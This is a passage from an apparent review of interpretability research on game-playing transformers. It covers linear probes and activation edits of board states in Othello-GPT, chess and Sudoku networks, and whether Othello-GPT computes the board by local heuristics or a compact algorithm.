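Here $d$ is the linear probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on the chosen square, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. They used the same kind of test as Li and colleagues and got an average of 0.10 errors, against 0.12 for the gradient method and 2.72 with no edit. They could also erase a disc by adding the "empty" direction. Another linear probe identified which discs the latest move had flipped. Subtracting its direction made the network predict largely as if a chosen disc had not flipped, which reduced the errors from 1.69 to 0.49.

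It makes sense for the network to use these labels. The rules are the same for both players, so a neuron that detects a line of "yours" ending in "mine" is useful on every move. If the network labelled squares by colour, it would need one such neuron for Black and another for White.

The network may not predict moves from the board alone. Nanda and colleagues noticed that from about move 30, the network increasingly often had the right legal moves at an earlier layer than it had the complete board. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may often be good enough. But the edits still worked in these positions, reducing the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network seems to combine the board with some shortcuts.

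### What a failed linear probe shows

Othello-GPT's representation of the board looked non-linear because the researchers had probed for the colour of the pieces, but it was linear in a variable they hadn't tried. A linear probe's failure alone doesn't show whether the network lacks the information, holds it in a non-linear form, or divides the problem up differently from the researcher.

Holding a second variable fixed sometimes helps. If a researcher trains the probe only on positions where Black is to move, $t$ is always +1 and colour equals $m$, so a linear probe for black and white should succeed. But the researcher must first suspect that the turn matters, which is easy in a two-player game and much harder in ordinary text, where nobody has a list of the variables that might be involved.

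Nanda and colleagues warn against projecting human preconceptions onto a network. In their example, a network that computes gravity has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. Since gravitational force depends on squared distance, the second description may be more natural.

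A claim of linearity can also be empty, because any code is linear in some variable if researchers can invent the variable after looking at the activations. The case for "mine" and "yours" is much stronger, because these labels have a simple meaning in the rules, apply in the same way to all 64 squares, and lead to edits with the predicted results. A proposed non-linear code should meet a similar standard. Researchers should report which simpler variables they tried first, and whether editing the code has any effect that editing those variables does not.

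### Small networks can have a readable board that they don't use

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found the same linear representation of the board in an eight-layer network that they trained themselves. The accuracy of their probes rose from 90.8% at the first layer to 99.5% at the sixth, while probes for black and white stayed at about 75% throughout. They also trained smaller networks, the smallest with one layer and one attention head. It played legal moves about 95% of the time, and a probe could read the board from its only layer about as well as from the first layer of the eight-layer network.

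To test whether these networks use their internal representation of the board, researchers took a position with two possible next moves, A and B. They ran the network on the game with B but edited one layer's activations so that the probe read the board that A would have produced. If the network uses that representation to predict moves, its scores for the following move should resemble the scores it gives after A.

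The edits worked best in the middle layers of the eight-layer network and early in the game. Edits at the last two layers had no visible effect, although the probe was most accurate there. A network with four layers and one head behaved much like the eight-layer one. In the one-layer network the edits had no effect, so Hazineh and colleagues concluded that it does not choose moves using the board state that a probe can read from it. This network resembles network B in the earlier example, where a probe could read the colour of f5 from units that had no effect on the output.

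That conclusion may be slightly too strong. After its only layer, a one-layer network just computes the weighted sums that score the moves. Legality depends on combinations of squares, which a weighted sum can't detect, so an edit at that point would probably fail even if the network had used some information about the board inside the layer. The comparison was also fairly small, averaging results over 50 games. The experiment does show that a board can be 90% readable at a point where changing it makes no difference to the output.

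### Editing the board in other networks

Later work has mostly built on the vector method. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, reports near-perfect edits of Othello-GPT by adding vectors along probe directions. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) applies the method to several squares at once by adding several vectors.

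Most of these edits involve several layers. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) plausibly attributes this to the layers building up a representation of the board gradually and using it as they go. If so, one layer is enough for reading the board, but controlling it may take edits at more than one.

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks of Othello-GPT's size on ordinary Othello mixed with one variant of the game. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost trapped discs, and in another it removes the trapped discs. They then trained separate probes for each game. Using the probes for ordinary Othello, they could edit the network's representation of the variant's board nearly as well as with the variant's own probes. This suggests that the network represents the contents of a square in the same way under both sets of rules. They made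 these edits at all eight layers, which they caution may change the activations more than necessary.

Some move lists are legal both in ordinary Othello and in a variant that flips only the outermost discs, but lead to different boards in the two games. Chawla and colleagues traced which rules the network follows to a few components in the fourth and fifth layers. Before any edit, moves legal only in ordinary Othello received 48% of the probability that the network gave to moves legal in just one of the games. Steering those components raised this share to 68% or lowered it to 1%, depending on the direction. So one can change which rules the network follows separately from the board.

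Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, ran a much larger test on chess. They trained a 12-layer transformer on 94 million online games, and 99.9% of its recommended moves were legal. For each test position, they found the square that the network rated most likely to come next in the move list, then removed the piece on that square from the internal board by subtracting the probe's direction for that piece. They then measured how much probability the network assigned to moves that were legal without the piece.

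The edit raised the total probability on such moves from 41.0% to 88.8%. A random vector of the same length left the network's first choice unchanged 98.75% of the time, so the direction of the edit mattered and not just its size. Adding the network's own activations from six tokens later in the game put only 62.0% of the probability on moves legal in the later position, perhaps because a whole activation vector contains much more than the board.

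This test is easier to pass than the ones in Othello. An edit that only made the network less likely to choose the square would also shift probability to other legal moves, without removing a piece from any internal board. In Othello, changing a disc also makes new moves legal, and the network has to predict those moves too. Davis and colleagues give one example that is harder to explain without an internal board. After the moves e2e4 d7d5, the network gave 75.8% of its probability to capturing the pawn on d5. They edited four squares so that Black's pawns stood as if Black had played e7e5 instead, which leaves White's e-pawn with no legal move. The network then gave almost no probability to moving that pawn and 76% to moving the pawn on d2.

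Edits also have to be the right strength. Davis and colleagues found that weak edits had little or no effect and very strong ones made the output nonsensical. *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)*, which also studies a chess network, recommends reducing the strength exponentially as the move list gets longer.

Davis and colleagues also tried edits based on sparse autoencoders with 12,288 dictionary items per layer. These edits barely improved on the 41% that the network scored with no edit. They attribute this to how a sparse autoencoder is trained: it learns whatever parts make the activations easy to reconstruct, and these need not match pieces and squares. Adding a different vector to the same activations did change the network's representation of the board, so a researcher who had tried only sparse autoencoders could have wrongly concluded that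 the network had no editable representation of it.

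## In what units do networks encode other games?

The Othello researchers probed one square at a time, and with the labels "mine" and "yours" they could read and edit nearly the whole board. A person would also describe the board by its squares, but a network might divide a game into different units. A unit here is whatever a single direction in the activations represents, such as "f5 is mine".

### Chess: squares and the strength of the players

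Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, tested whether a network tracks a chess board without training a probe. They trained a 12-layer transformer on 200,000 games in a notation that gives only squares, so f1b5 means that the piece on f1 moves to b5. If a prompt stops after "f1", the network has to predict a square that this piece can reach, which depends on what the piece is and what is in its way. Its top prediction was legal 97.7% of the time for pieces that the players actually moved next, and 91.9% for other movable pieces. In a second version, some moves in the training games began with a letter for the type of piece. A prompt could then end in "N", for knight, and the network had to predict a knight's square. It predicted the square of a movable piece of the right type at least 99.6% of the time.

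Prompts like these can only test what the notation can express. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) instead probed networks trained to predict the next character in 16 million online games. In a 16-layer network, linear probes identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% in an untrained copy. Karvonen also edited the network's internal board, much as Davis and colleagues did, by deleting a piece that the network was about to move. This raised the share of moves that were legal on the altered board from 40.5% to 92.0%.

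These results still use squares as the unit, but Karvonen also found an estimate of the players' strength, which isn't a property of any square. This estimate helps the network predict moves because strong and weak players choose different ones. A probe distinguished players with a chess rating below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% in the untrained copy.

Karvonen edited this estimate by subtracting the average activation in 2,000 weak games from the average in 2,000 strong ones and adding the difference to the network's activations while it played the chess engine Stockfish at its lowest level. In games that began with 20 random moves, the edit raised the network's win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%. The probe had classed 99.4% of such games as weak play, so the network was probably imitating weak players before the edit. From the normal starting position, the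 same edit raised the win rate only from 69.6% to 72.3%, while subtracting the difference instead cut it to 11.9%.

### Why Sudoku could favour other units

A Sudoku grid has 81 cells in nine rows and nine columns, divided into nine three-by-three boxes. Some cells start with digits, called clues. The solver fills the rest so that each row, column and box contains every digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. Here, a group is any row, column or box. Every cell belongs to three groups, and a digit is a candidate for an empty cell if none of that cell's groups contains the digit.

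Take the cell in the centre of the grid. Suppose its row contains 1, 4 and 7, its column 2, 4 and 9, and its box 3, 5 and 7. That leaves 6 and 8 as candidates. For four of the digits, the working is:

| Digit | In the row? | In the column? | In the box? | Groups containing it | Candidate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | yes | yes | no | 2 | no |
| 7 | yes | no | yes | 2 | no |
| 9 | no | yes | no | 1 | no |
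| 8 | no | no | no | 0 | yes |

Let $p$ be 1 if a group contains the digit and 0 if it doesn't. The score

$$s = 0.5 - (p_{\text{row}} + p_{\text{column}} + p_{\text{box}})$$

is positive only for candidates. It is a weighted sum plus an offset, so a linear probe can read candidates from a record of which digits each group contains. If a 6 now appears elsewhere in the column, only 8 remains. Sudoku players call such a cell a naked single.

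The digits in filled cells are a different matter, as these two arrangements of four cells show:

| | Arrangement A | Arrangement B |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1, columns 1 and 2 | 5, 6 | 6, 5 |
| Row 4, columns 1 and 2 | 6, 5 | 5, 6 |

In both arrangements, rows 1 and 4, columns 1 and 2 and the two boxes involved each contain a 5 and a 6. No probe could tell A from B using only a record of what each group contains. A solver doesn't need to tell them apart, because both leave the same empty cells with the same candidates, and the rest of the puzzle therefore has the same solution.

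### Probing a Sudoku network

Shah, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, had already shown that a transformer's answers mostly match the candidates for a cell. They gave their network the row and column of an empty cell and compared its highest-scoring digits with the candidates that a conventional solver had left for that cell. In puzzles the network solved correctly, the average overlap was 93% with 35 cells filled and 99% with 75 filled. The test used the cell as its unit and measured only the output, so it could not show how the network stored the candidates.

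In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) examined the internals of an eight-layer transformer they had trained on 2.7 million puzzles. The training largely followed *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error* (2025). Each training sequence lists the clues, then a marker, then the steps of a conventional solver, including wrong guesses and the points where it abandons them. A single token represents a whole placement, such as a 9 in row 3, column 5, so nothing in the input indicates which placements share a row. The network completely solved 97.5% of 150,000 new puzzles.

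Kniazev and Fijalkow probed the activations at the marker, after the last clue and before the network's first placement. They trained three sets of linear probes:

| What the probes read | Number of probes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which digit is in a cell | 81 | levels off at about 80% |
| Whether a digit is a candidate for a cell | 729 | perfect in layers 4 to 6 |
| Whether a group contains a digit | 243 | perfect from the middle layers on |

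The results from the first set alone are consistent with an imperfect record of the cells, but a record of the groups could also explain much of the 80%. The digit in a filled cell must be present in all three of the cell's groups, and early in a puzzle few other digits will be, so a probe that picks a digit present in all three would often be right.

The other two sets are both perfectly accurate, so the directions of the candidate probes are more informative than accuracy. Kniazev and Fijalkow compared probes for the same digit in different cells using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the sixth layer, the similarity averaged about 0.33 for cells that share one group, 0.65 for those that share two, and close to 0 for those that share none.

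These are almost exactly the values one would expect if the network stored only the groups. Suppose each group has its own direction for the digit, all of them perpendicular and of length one, and a candidate probe adds up the directions of the cell's three groups. (The minus sign in the score above makes no difference here, because it applies to both probes.) Two cells that share only their row then have a similarity of

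$$\frac{(r + c + b) \cdot (r + c' + b')}{\sqrt{3} \times \sqrt{3}} = \frac{1}{3}$$

where $r$ is the direction for the shared row and the other letters stand for the separate columns and boxes. Sharing two groups gives 2/3 and sharing none gives 0. If the network had an independent direction for each cell's candidates, all the similarities should be near 0. There also wouldn't be room for 729 perpendicular directions, since each activation vector has only 576 numbers, but 243 fit easily.

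Kniazev and Fijalkow applied the group probes, without retraining, to later points in the solution, and accuracy fell towards zero as the grid filled up. This drop was misleading, because the probes' AUROC stayed at about 1.0 in the middle layers, meaning their directions still separated present digits from absent ones almost perfectly. Accuracy fell because training had fitted each probe's offset $b$ to emptier grids.

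### Does the network use the groups?

To find out, Kniazev and Fijalkow took 300 puzzles and made the network's activations indicate that its next placement had already happened. If $x_{\text{before}}$ is the activation before a digit goes into a cell and $x_{\text{after}}$ the activation afterwards, the edited activation is

$$x' = x_{\text{before}} + \sum_{S} \left(\hat{w}_S \cdot x_{\text{after}} - \hat{w}_S \cdot x_{\text{before}}\right)\hat{w}_S$$

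Here $S$ runs over the cell's row, column and box, and $\hat{w}_S$ is the probe's direction for "this group contains the digit", scaled to length one. The formula for patching along one direction is applied here to three directions. If the network uses these directions, it should stop proposing that digit for that cell.

The network's top prediction changed in 99% of cases. At layer 4, where the effect was largest, the average score of the original placement fell from 16.8 to −7.9.

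The 99% is limited evidence on its own, because damaging the activations could also change the prediction. Edits at the two earliest points tested changed it in 99% and 95% of cases, although the record of the groups becomes stable only at layer 4. The results at layers 3 and 4 are more informative. After those edits, about three quarters of the new top predictions were legal on the original grid, so the network was still following the rules most of the time. Comparing the edits with random vectors of the same size, as Davis and colleagues did for chess, would help show whether the edits changed the record of the groups or just damaged the activations. Kniazev and Fijalkow note that their causal evidence for these directions comes from a single patching procedure.

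Kniazev and Fijalkow found that several attention heads in the middle layers attend mostly to one box, or to three neighbouring rows or columns. They replaced the output of three such heads, one at a time, with its average over many puzzles. The scores of placements that repeat a digit then rose by 0.94 to 1.69 in the head's area and fell slightly in a comparable area elsewhere. Each head therefore seems to suppress digits that its part of the grid already contains.

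Cells become the unit again at the end of the network. In the last MLP, 91 neurons each respond when one particular cell is a naked single. Together they cover the whole grid, with one neuron for each of 71 cells and two for each of the other 10. Each neuron raises the scores of all nine digits in its cell by almost the same amount, which makes the network choose that cell over others but doesn't determine the digit. In about 99% of cases, the right digit already scores higher than the other eight before the last MLP.

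To test this, Kniazev and Fijalkow used 1,000 positions with two naked singles and fixed the neurons for one of them at their average value. The probability of the correct placement in that cell fell by 0.59, while the score for the other naked single rose slightly. This intervention is more convincing than the overwriting because it affected one cell and left a similar one on the same grid almost unchanged.

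### What determines the unit?

Kniazev and Fijalkow conclude that the network's representation follows the constraints of the puzzle rather than its appearance as a grid of cells. In earlier studies of Othello, chess and mazes, they say, the unit was always the cell. That isn't quite right for mazes, since *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) describes features that encode connections between cells.

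Othello is harder to reconcile with their conclusion, because its rules act on lines of discs but the network represents single squares. Networks may keep the distinctions that affect later predictions. Exchanging the 5s and 6s in the earlier example doesn't affect the rest of a Sudoku puzzle, but exchanging a black disc and a white one in Othello will often change which moves are legal. This would also explain the estimate of playing strength in chess. But the Sudoku results come from one architecture and one kind of puzzle, so they can't establish a general rule.

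Chawla and colleagues provide further evidence in MetaOthello, their set of Othello variants. For each network that had learned two games, they compared the probe directions for one game with those for the other, both as they were and after rotating one set of directions to fit the other as closely as possible. A rotation turns all the vectors together and preserves their lengths and the angles between them. Besides the two variants with different flipping rules, they used one with the same rules as Othello but different tokens for the squares. The average similarities were roughly:

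| Variant | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Flips only the outermost trapped discs | 0.95 | slightly higher |
| Removes trapped discs | 0.67 | above 0.90 in most layers |
| Same rules, shuffled tokens | 0.03 | 0.98 |

Random directions reach 0.68 after rotation, because a rotation in 512 dimensions has many free parameters, but 0.98 is far above that. Chawla and colleagues also fitted a single rotation to the activations of all layers. When they applied it at any layer except the last while the network processed an ordinary game, the network predicted the corresponding moves in the shuffled game almost perfectly. The network had therefore learned two representations of the same board, related by a rotation.

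Edits with ordinary Othello's probes worked on the variants' boards even where the similarity was only 0.67. The codes need not be identical for this to happen, because a vector with that similarity to the right direction still has two thirds of its length along that direction, and the edits added such vectors at all eight layers.

The codes for the two games differ mainly where the games themselves differ. In the network that learned the variant with outermost flips, the more often the two games disagree about a square, the less similar the square's directions are between the games. By the last layer, the chance of disagreement explains 95% of the variation in similarity. The directions for "empty" are almost the same in both games, which makes sense because a filled square never becomes empty again in either.

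The variant that removes discs has so many possible games that its random training games almost never stay legal in ordinary Othello beyond about move 12. A longer move list that is legal in both games therefore almost certainly comes from ordinary Othello. On such lists, probes at layer 5 recovered the ordinary board with about 99% accuracy but the variant's board with only 67%, although the variant's probes were accurate on typical games of that variant. This fits the idea that a network keeps the information it uses to make predictions.

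### A probe finds only the units it is given

Each probe tests for a property that a researcher has already thought of. Karvonen could look for playing strength because the database listed the players' ratings. In the network that learned Othello with shuffled tokens, directions from one game would have revealed almost nothing about the other, even though the two boards differ only by a rotation.

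A partly correct guess about a network's units can help find the right ones. In Sudoku, the overlap between the candidate probes pointed to the groups, so comparing probe directions can be useful even when all the probes are accurate. This only works if the first guess is close enough for its probes to detect something.

Sparse autoencoders don't need labels in advance, and the maze study used them to find features for the connections between cells. In the chess experiments of Davis and colleagues, however, edits based on sparse autoencoders had almost no effect.

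Kniazev and Fijalkow also had the advantage that the rules of Sudoku are defined in terms of rows, columns and boxes. The rules of chess give much less guidance about what a strong chess network such as Leela needs to represent.

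## Does the network compute the board by one rule or by many local ones?

Othello-GPT has to turn a list of moves into a board, which a linear probe can then read, and work out the legal moves from that board. A programmer would write a short procedure for each step. The first would start with the four central discs and, for each move, place a disc, check outwards from it in all eight directions, and flip the discs it traps. The second would check outwards from every empty square in the same way.

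Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) examined individual neurons and attention heads in Othello-GPT and found little sign of such a procedure. Their best guess was that the network uses a large collection of heuristics, rules of thumb that each apply to a small part of the board and are sometimes wrong. They couldn't rule out that it also contains a compact algorithm. (Studies of the network's inner workings number its eight layers from 0 to 7, so layer 5 is the sixth.)

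### Finding the empty squares

Empty squares are the easiest part of the board to compute, because discs never leave the board and the order of the moves doesn't matter. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, a working note accompanying Lin and colleagues' report, traces how the network identifies them. For each of the 60 playable squares, the MLP in layer 0 seems to have one neuron that activates only when the latest move was on that square. The neuron then shifts the residual stream away from the probe's direction for "empty".

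Attention heads in layer 0 bring in the earlier moves. One head carries over the previous move, another the move before that, and others attend to all the earlier moves of one player. The note checks the heads for the last two moves in detail and conjectures that the rest work similarly.

### A rule of thumb for colours

Colours are harder because they depend on the order of the moves. A second working note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, traces one rule through layers 0 and 1. If the latest move was A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, the network marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs", which is equivalent to "yours" in the probes of Nanda and colleagues. Letters stand for rows here, so the four squares run in a line from the edge of the board to the centre. D4 is occupied from the start of the game, which is presumably why the rule doesn't include that condition.

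The rule is a reasonable guess because every move must flip at least one disc, and if B4 and C4 are occupied, the player who took A4 may well have captured discs along that line. But the move may have flipped discs along the edge or a diagonal instead, and the rule doesn't take the discs' colours into account.

A single neuron in layer 1 makes the update. It activates when the residual stream indicates that A4 was the latest move, and its output pushes all three squares towards "theirs". If B4 is empty, a neuron in layer 0 blocks the layer 1 neuron. If B4 appears earlier in the move list, three attention heads keep the layer 0 neuron inactive. The note doesn't trace how the network checks C4.

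The note tests the rule on 50 games. In 13 of them, at least one of B4 and C4 was not "theirs" after the move to A4. In six of these, one of the two squares was empty and the neuron stayed inactive, as the rule predicts. In the other seven, B4, C4 or both were "mine", but the neuron activated anyway and pushed their colour on the network's internal board the wrong way. The network corrected this by layer 1 in one game and by layer 3 or 4 in the other six.

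Lin and colleagues also saw the probe's readings for many squares rise and fall repeatedly across layers 0 to 4, as one would expect if many fallible rules were adding evidence for and against each colour. Still, the rule described here is one of what may be thousands. It explained only 20–25% of the change even in the example that led to its discovery, where the network's representation of C4 went from undecided to "theirs".

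### Copying colours from earlier moves

Nanda et al. and Hazineh et al. found attention heads that attend to only one player's moves. Maar later proposed, in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (2025), that these heads copy each disc's colour from earlier moves, so that the MLPs only have to place the new disc and flip the trapped ones. Heads that attend to the same player's moves can copy "mine" and "yours" unchanged, while those that attend to the other player's moves have to swap them.

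The heads give recent moves more weight, and a disc's colour counts for more at a move that flipped it. Roughly, the heads together give a disc the score

$$s = \sum_k a_k\, r_k\, m_k$$

Here $a_k$ is the attention to the move $k$ steps back. The value $m_k$ is +1 if the record at that move makes the disc "mine" for the current player and −1 if it makes it "yours", and $r_k$ is larger if that move flipped the disc. Suppose the attention to the last three moves is 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The records from the last two moves wrongly make the disc "yours", each with $r_k = 1$, but the move before them flipped it to "mine", with $r_k = 4$. The score is −0.4 − 0.3 + 0.8 = 0.1, which is positive, so the copied colour is correctly "mine". Maar describes a real case like this, in which attention in layer 1 corrected a disc's colour because of a flip three moves earlier.

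Maar tested the idea on 64,000 games by reducing the input of the attention layers to the directions for "mine", "yours" and "flipped" plus the average activation. The layers then produced the same colour as in their normal output for 81.8% of occupied squares, and for up to 97% at some layers, moves and squares. The "flipped" direction alone gave 76.8%. Guessing would get about half right, so copying seems to be a large part of what attention does, but Maar considers the account only a rough approximation.

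Colour copying treats every disc in much the same way, whatever the pattern around it, so it doesn't fit a purely rule-based account. The heads' attention also barely changes from game to game. But the mechanism is partly local, because different heads handle different regions of the board.

*Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (He, Ge and colleagues, 2024) traced a similar division of labour for one position in a smaller, six-layer Othello network. Attention in layer 0 collected three consecutive moves along a line, with their colours. The MLP in layer 1 worked like an AND gate, marking the middle disc as flipped when the three colours were white, black and white. Attention in layer 2 then combined this result with colours from the two previous moves.

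Maar expected the MLPs of Othello-GPT to detect flips in this way too, and found individual neurons that seemed to do so. Maar then defined a rule for every possible line of flipped discs and assigned to each rule the neurons that were more active when it applied. To test these assignments, Maar fixed all neurons at their average values on each move, except those assigned to the rules that applied. If the assignments were right, the network should still have flipped the same discs. It did no better than with all the neurons fixed, except in later layers, where the test left many neurons unfixed.

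Maar calls this mild evidence against individual neurons following interpretable rules, and warns that the criterion for assigning neurons may have been too loose and that the code may have had a bug. The test also covered only exact flipping rules. The A4 rule ignores colours, so it would not have qualified, and a network that relied on such guesses would also have failed the test.

### Neurons that recognise legal moves

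The evidence for local rules is stronger at the next step, from the board to the legal moves. Lin and colleagues call each line of discs that can make a move legal a pattern, and count 1,036 of them. They treated each neuron as a detector that reports a pattern whenever its activation exceeds a threshold, and scored it by F1, which combines two measures:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Precision, $P$, is the share of the neuron's activations that occur in positions containing its pattern. Recall, $R$, is the share of positions containing the pattern in which the neuron is active. If a neuron is active in 100 positions, 90 of which contain its pattern, and inactive in another 30 that contain it, then $P = 0.9$, $R = 0.75$ and $F_1 = 0.82$.

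Across 60,000 positions, 610 neurons scored above 0.99 at detecting a set of patterns that all make the same move legal. Such neurons in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2% of the 1,036 patterns. Lowering the threshold to 0.9 raised coverage to 90.6%.

Lin and colleagues then switched off these neurons in games that contained their patterns. In layers 3 to 6, this lowered the probability of the corresponding move by 1.5% on average and changed that of other squares by 0.03%. In layer 7, it raised the move's probability by 15%, so the neurons in this last layer suppress legal moves. Lin and colleagues suggest that this evens out the predictions, since every legal move is equally likely in random games. They also found neurons that respond mainly to how many moves have been played. These could raise the scores of corners and edges late in the game, which helps prediction but isn't part of the rules.

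In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search for rules by training a decision tree to predict each neuron's activation. A tree makes each prediction from a sequence of up to four yes-or-no questions about the contents of any square, the latest move and the discs it flipped. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation ($R^2 > 0.7$) for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Replacing well-described neurons with their trees left the network's predictions largely intact, while removing those neurons sharply reduced its performance.

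A further test checked whether the neurons respond to particular lines. For each playable square, Singh and colleagues chose two three-square lines that would make the move legal, one diagonal and one along a row or column. They switched off the neurons whose trees respond to one of the lines, then compared positions that contained only that line with positions that contained only the other. For the 48 playable squares outside the central four-by-four area, the results were:

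| Effect on the move's probability | Targeted line | Control line |
|---|---|---|
| Average drop | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Fell below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% |
| Fell below 5% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| Fell below 1% | 7.7% | 0.8% |

The contrast was weaker for the 12 playable squares next to the centre. With those included, the last row becomes 5.8% against 1.5%.

The neurons evidently respond to particular lines. But in about two thirds of cases the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, so the network must have other ways to recognise it. Maar found signs that one of them relies on attention, which seems to supply much of what the last MLP needs. When the last MLP received only the output of layer 0 and of the last attention layer, the network's top prediction was illegal in just 0.061% of cases, compared with 0.007% normally.

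### What the other neurons may be doing

More than half of the neurons in layer 5 have no good description, but some of them may still follow rules. A line of $n$ opposing discs involves $n + 2$ squares, so a tree limited to four questions can fully check only lines with at most two opposing discs, and 440 of the 1,036 patterns have more. Singh and colleagues mention this limit and add that other neurons may respond to continuous quantities, take part in mechanisms like the one Maar described, or represent something only in combination with other neurons.

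In *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) tried to separate such combinations in a six-layer network for a six-by-six board. Zhang replaced each MLP with a sparse dictionary of 8,192 items, which barely changed the accuracy of the network's predictions. Zhang then used decision trees to predict when each item was active from about 700 yes-or-no descriptions of the game. The share of items predicted with an F1 above 0.99 fell from 58.1% in the first layer to 1.8% in the last.

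That decline depends heavily on the threshold. At an F1 above 0.9, trees could still describe 71% of the items in the last layer, but most of those trees were deep, and there were nearly as many different rules as items. Combining 100 trees for each item helped only a little, and about 13% of items across all layers remained unexplained. Zhang attributes this to concepts missing from the 700 descriptions, which is possible, but these items might also have no short description in terms of the game.

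### Sixty moves in eight layers

A program that replays a game works through up to 60 moves, one after another. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, and at each move a layer can use only what the layers before it have produced:

$$x_t^{(l)} \text{ is computed from } x_1^{(l-1)}, \dots, x_t^{(l-1)}$$

Here $x_t^{(l)}$ is the activation at move $t$ after layer $l$. Suppose the board is always complete after layer 5. At move 21, the finished board for move 20 is then available to layer 6, but the network should already have finished the board for move 21 before that layer. A component that calculated flips from the complete previous board would need its own past output as input, and the network has no way to feed the finished board back into its early layers.

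The network therefore has to work from partly computed boards. It makes sense for it to use guesses that are usually right and that later layers can correct, so the A4 rule's misfires don't necessarily mean that the network failed to learn something better. Maar also found that each layer's internal board is very accurate up to some point in the game and then gets worse, as one would expect if each layer extended the correct board by a few more moves. Similarly, Nanda and colleagues' probes for just-flipped discs improved gradually, from an F1 of 0.75 in the first layer to 0.97 in the sixth.

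Having few layers doesn't rule out a compact algorithm. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to track the order of objects through a series of swaps. The models consistently learned one of two methods. One resembles an associative scan, which combines neighbouring swaps into pairs, then the pairs into fours, and so on, so 60 swaps take six rounds. The other first rules out some answers by checking whether the number of swaps is odd or even, then uses a scan.

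A scan works well here because any series of swaps combines into a single rearrangement that takes no more space to write down than the first one. Othello moves don't combine as easily, because the discs a move flips depend on the rest of the board, so it isn't clear that Othello-GPT can use the same shortcut.

### An algorithm can look like a list of checks

Circuits that add numbers show why a search for local rules may miss an algorithm. At school, one adds from right to left and carries as one goes, so adding two 64-digit binary numbers takes 64 steps. A parallel adder computes all the carries at once. Position $i$ receives a carry if both digits are 1 at some lower position $j$, and every position in between has at least one 1 to pass the carry along:

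$$c_i = \text{OR over all } j < i \text{ of } \big[\,a_j \text{ AND } b_j \text{ AND } (a_k \text{ OR } b_k) \text{ for every } k \text{ between } j \text{ and } i\,\big]$$

In 0111 + 0001, the rightmost position produces a carry and the next two pass it on, which gives 1000. For 64 digits, the circuit needs 2,080 of these checks. Someone who examined its parts one at a time would find many overlapping local rules and nothing that resembles carrying from right to left. Yet the circuit always adds correctly, and one line of mathematics describes the whole circuit.

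The rule for legal moves in Othello has the same form. If $s$ is a square and $d$ is a step in one of the eight directions, then a move to $s$ is legal if $s$ is empty and, for some $d$ and $n$,

$$s + d,\ \dots,\ s + nd \text{ are all "theirs" and } s + (n+1)d \text{ is "mine"}$$

Exactly 1,036 combinations fit on the board, the same as the number of patterns that Lin and colleagues report. This count includes 76 for the four central squares, where nobody can ever move. Hundreds of neurons that each check a few lines may be how a network runs this algorithm when it has to check every square at once.

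### Would a short description generate all the rules?

If an algorithm can look like a list of local checks, a good way to tell it from a list of heuristics is to ask whether a short description generates all the rules. Circuit theorists use a similar idea, called uniformity. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one size, so they require a single program that produces the right circuit for every size. The formula for the adder meets this requirement, and the formula for legal moves would work on an Othello board of any size.

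The neurons for legal moves come fairly close to meeting the criterion. The formula specifies in advance which patterns the network should detect, and the network detects 90.6% of them at the looser standard, or about 98% excluding the 76 that can't occur. But the formula doesn't account for the neurons that track the number of moves.

The case is much weaker for the rules that compute the board. A short description that generated the A4 rule should also generate similar rules elsewhere, but Lin and colleagues report that the rule doesn't carry over when shifted across the board. Shifting it is not quite a fair test, because the original line ends on a starting square. A better test would use the board's symmetries. The starting position looks the same after a half turn or a reflection in either long diagonal, so the A4 rule has three exact counterparts. If the network has all three, and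 the counterparts of its other rules, a short description becomes plausible. If many counterparts are missing, the network probably just has a list of separate rules.

Even if the network had a complete set of local rules, it would not necessarily contain the general rule they follow from. Othello-GPT has separate neurons for different squares, and training has to adjust each one from examples. A general rule would work equally well on common and rare patterns, whereas separately learned rules should fail mostly on the rare ones. Lin and colleagues suggest that such failures might explain the network's few illegal predictions.

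The network may also use both kinds of computation. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) argues that heuristics and exact computation can coexist in a language model that compares quantities, and that tests favouring one explanation needn't rule out the other.

The balance between one rule and many local ones may depend on how hard the training examples are for a network of a given depth. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) studies networks that learn to decide whether points in a graph are connected. The networks learned a general algorithm when most training graphs were within the limit of what their depth could handle and some were right at it, but relied too much on heuristics when the training graphs exceeded that limit. If the same is true for Othello, a deeper network, or one trained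 on shorter games, should rely less on heuristics to compute the board.

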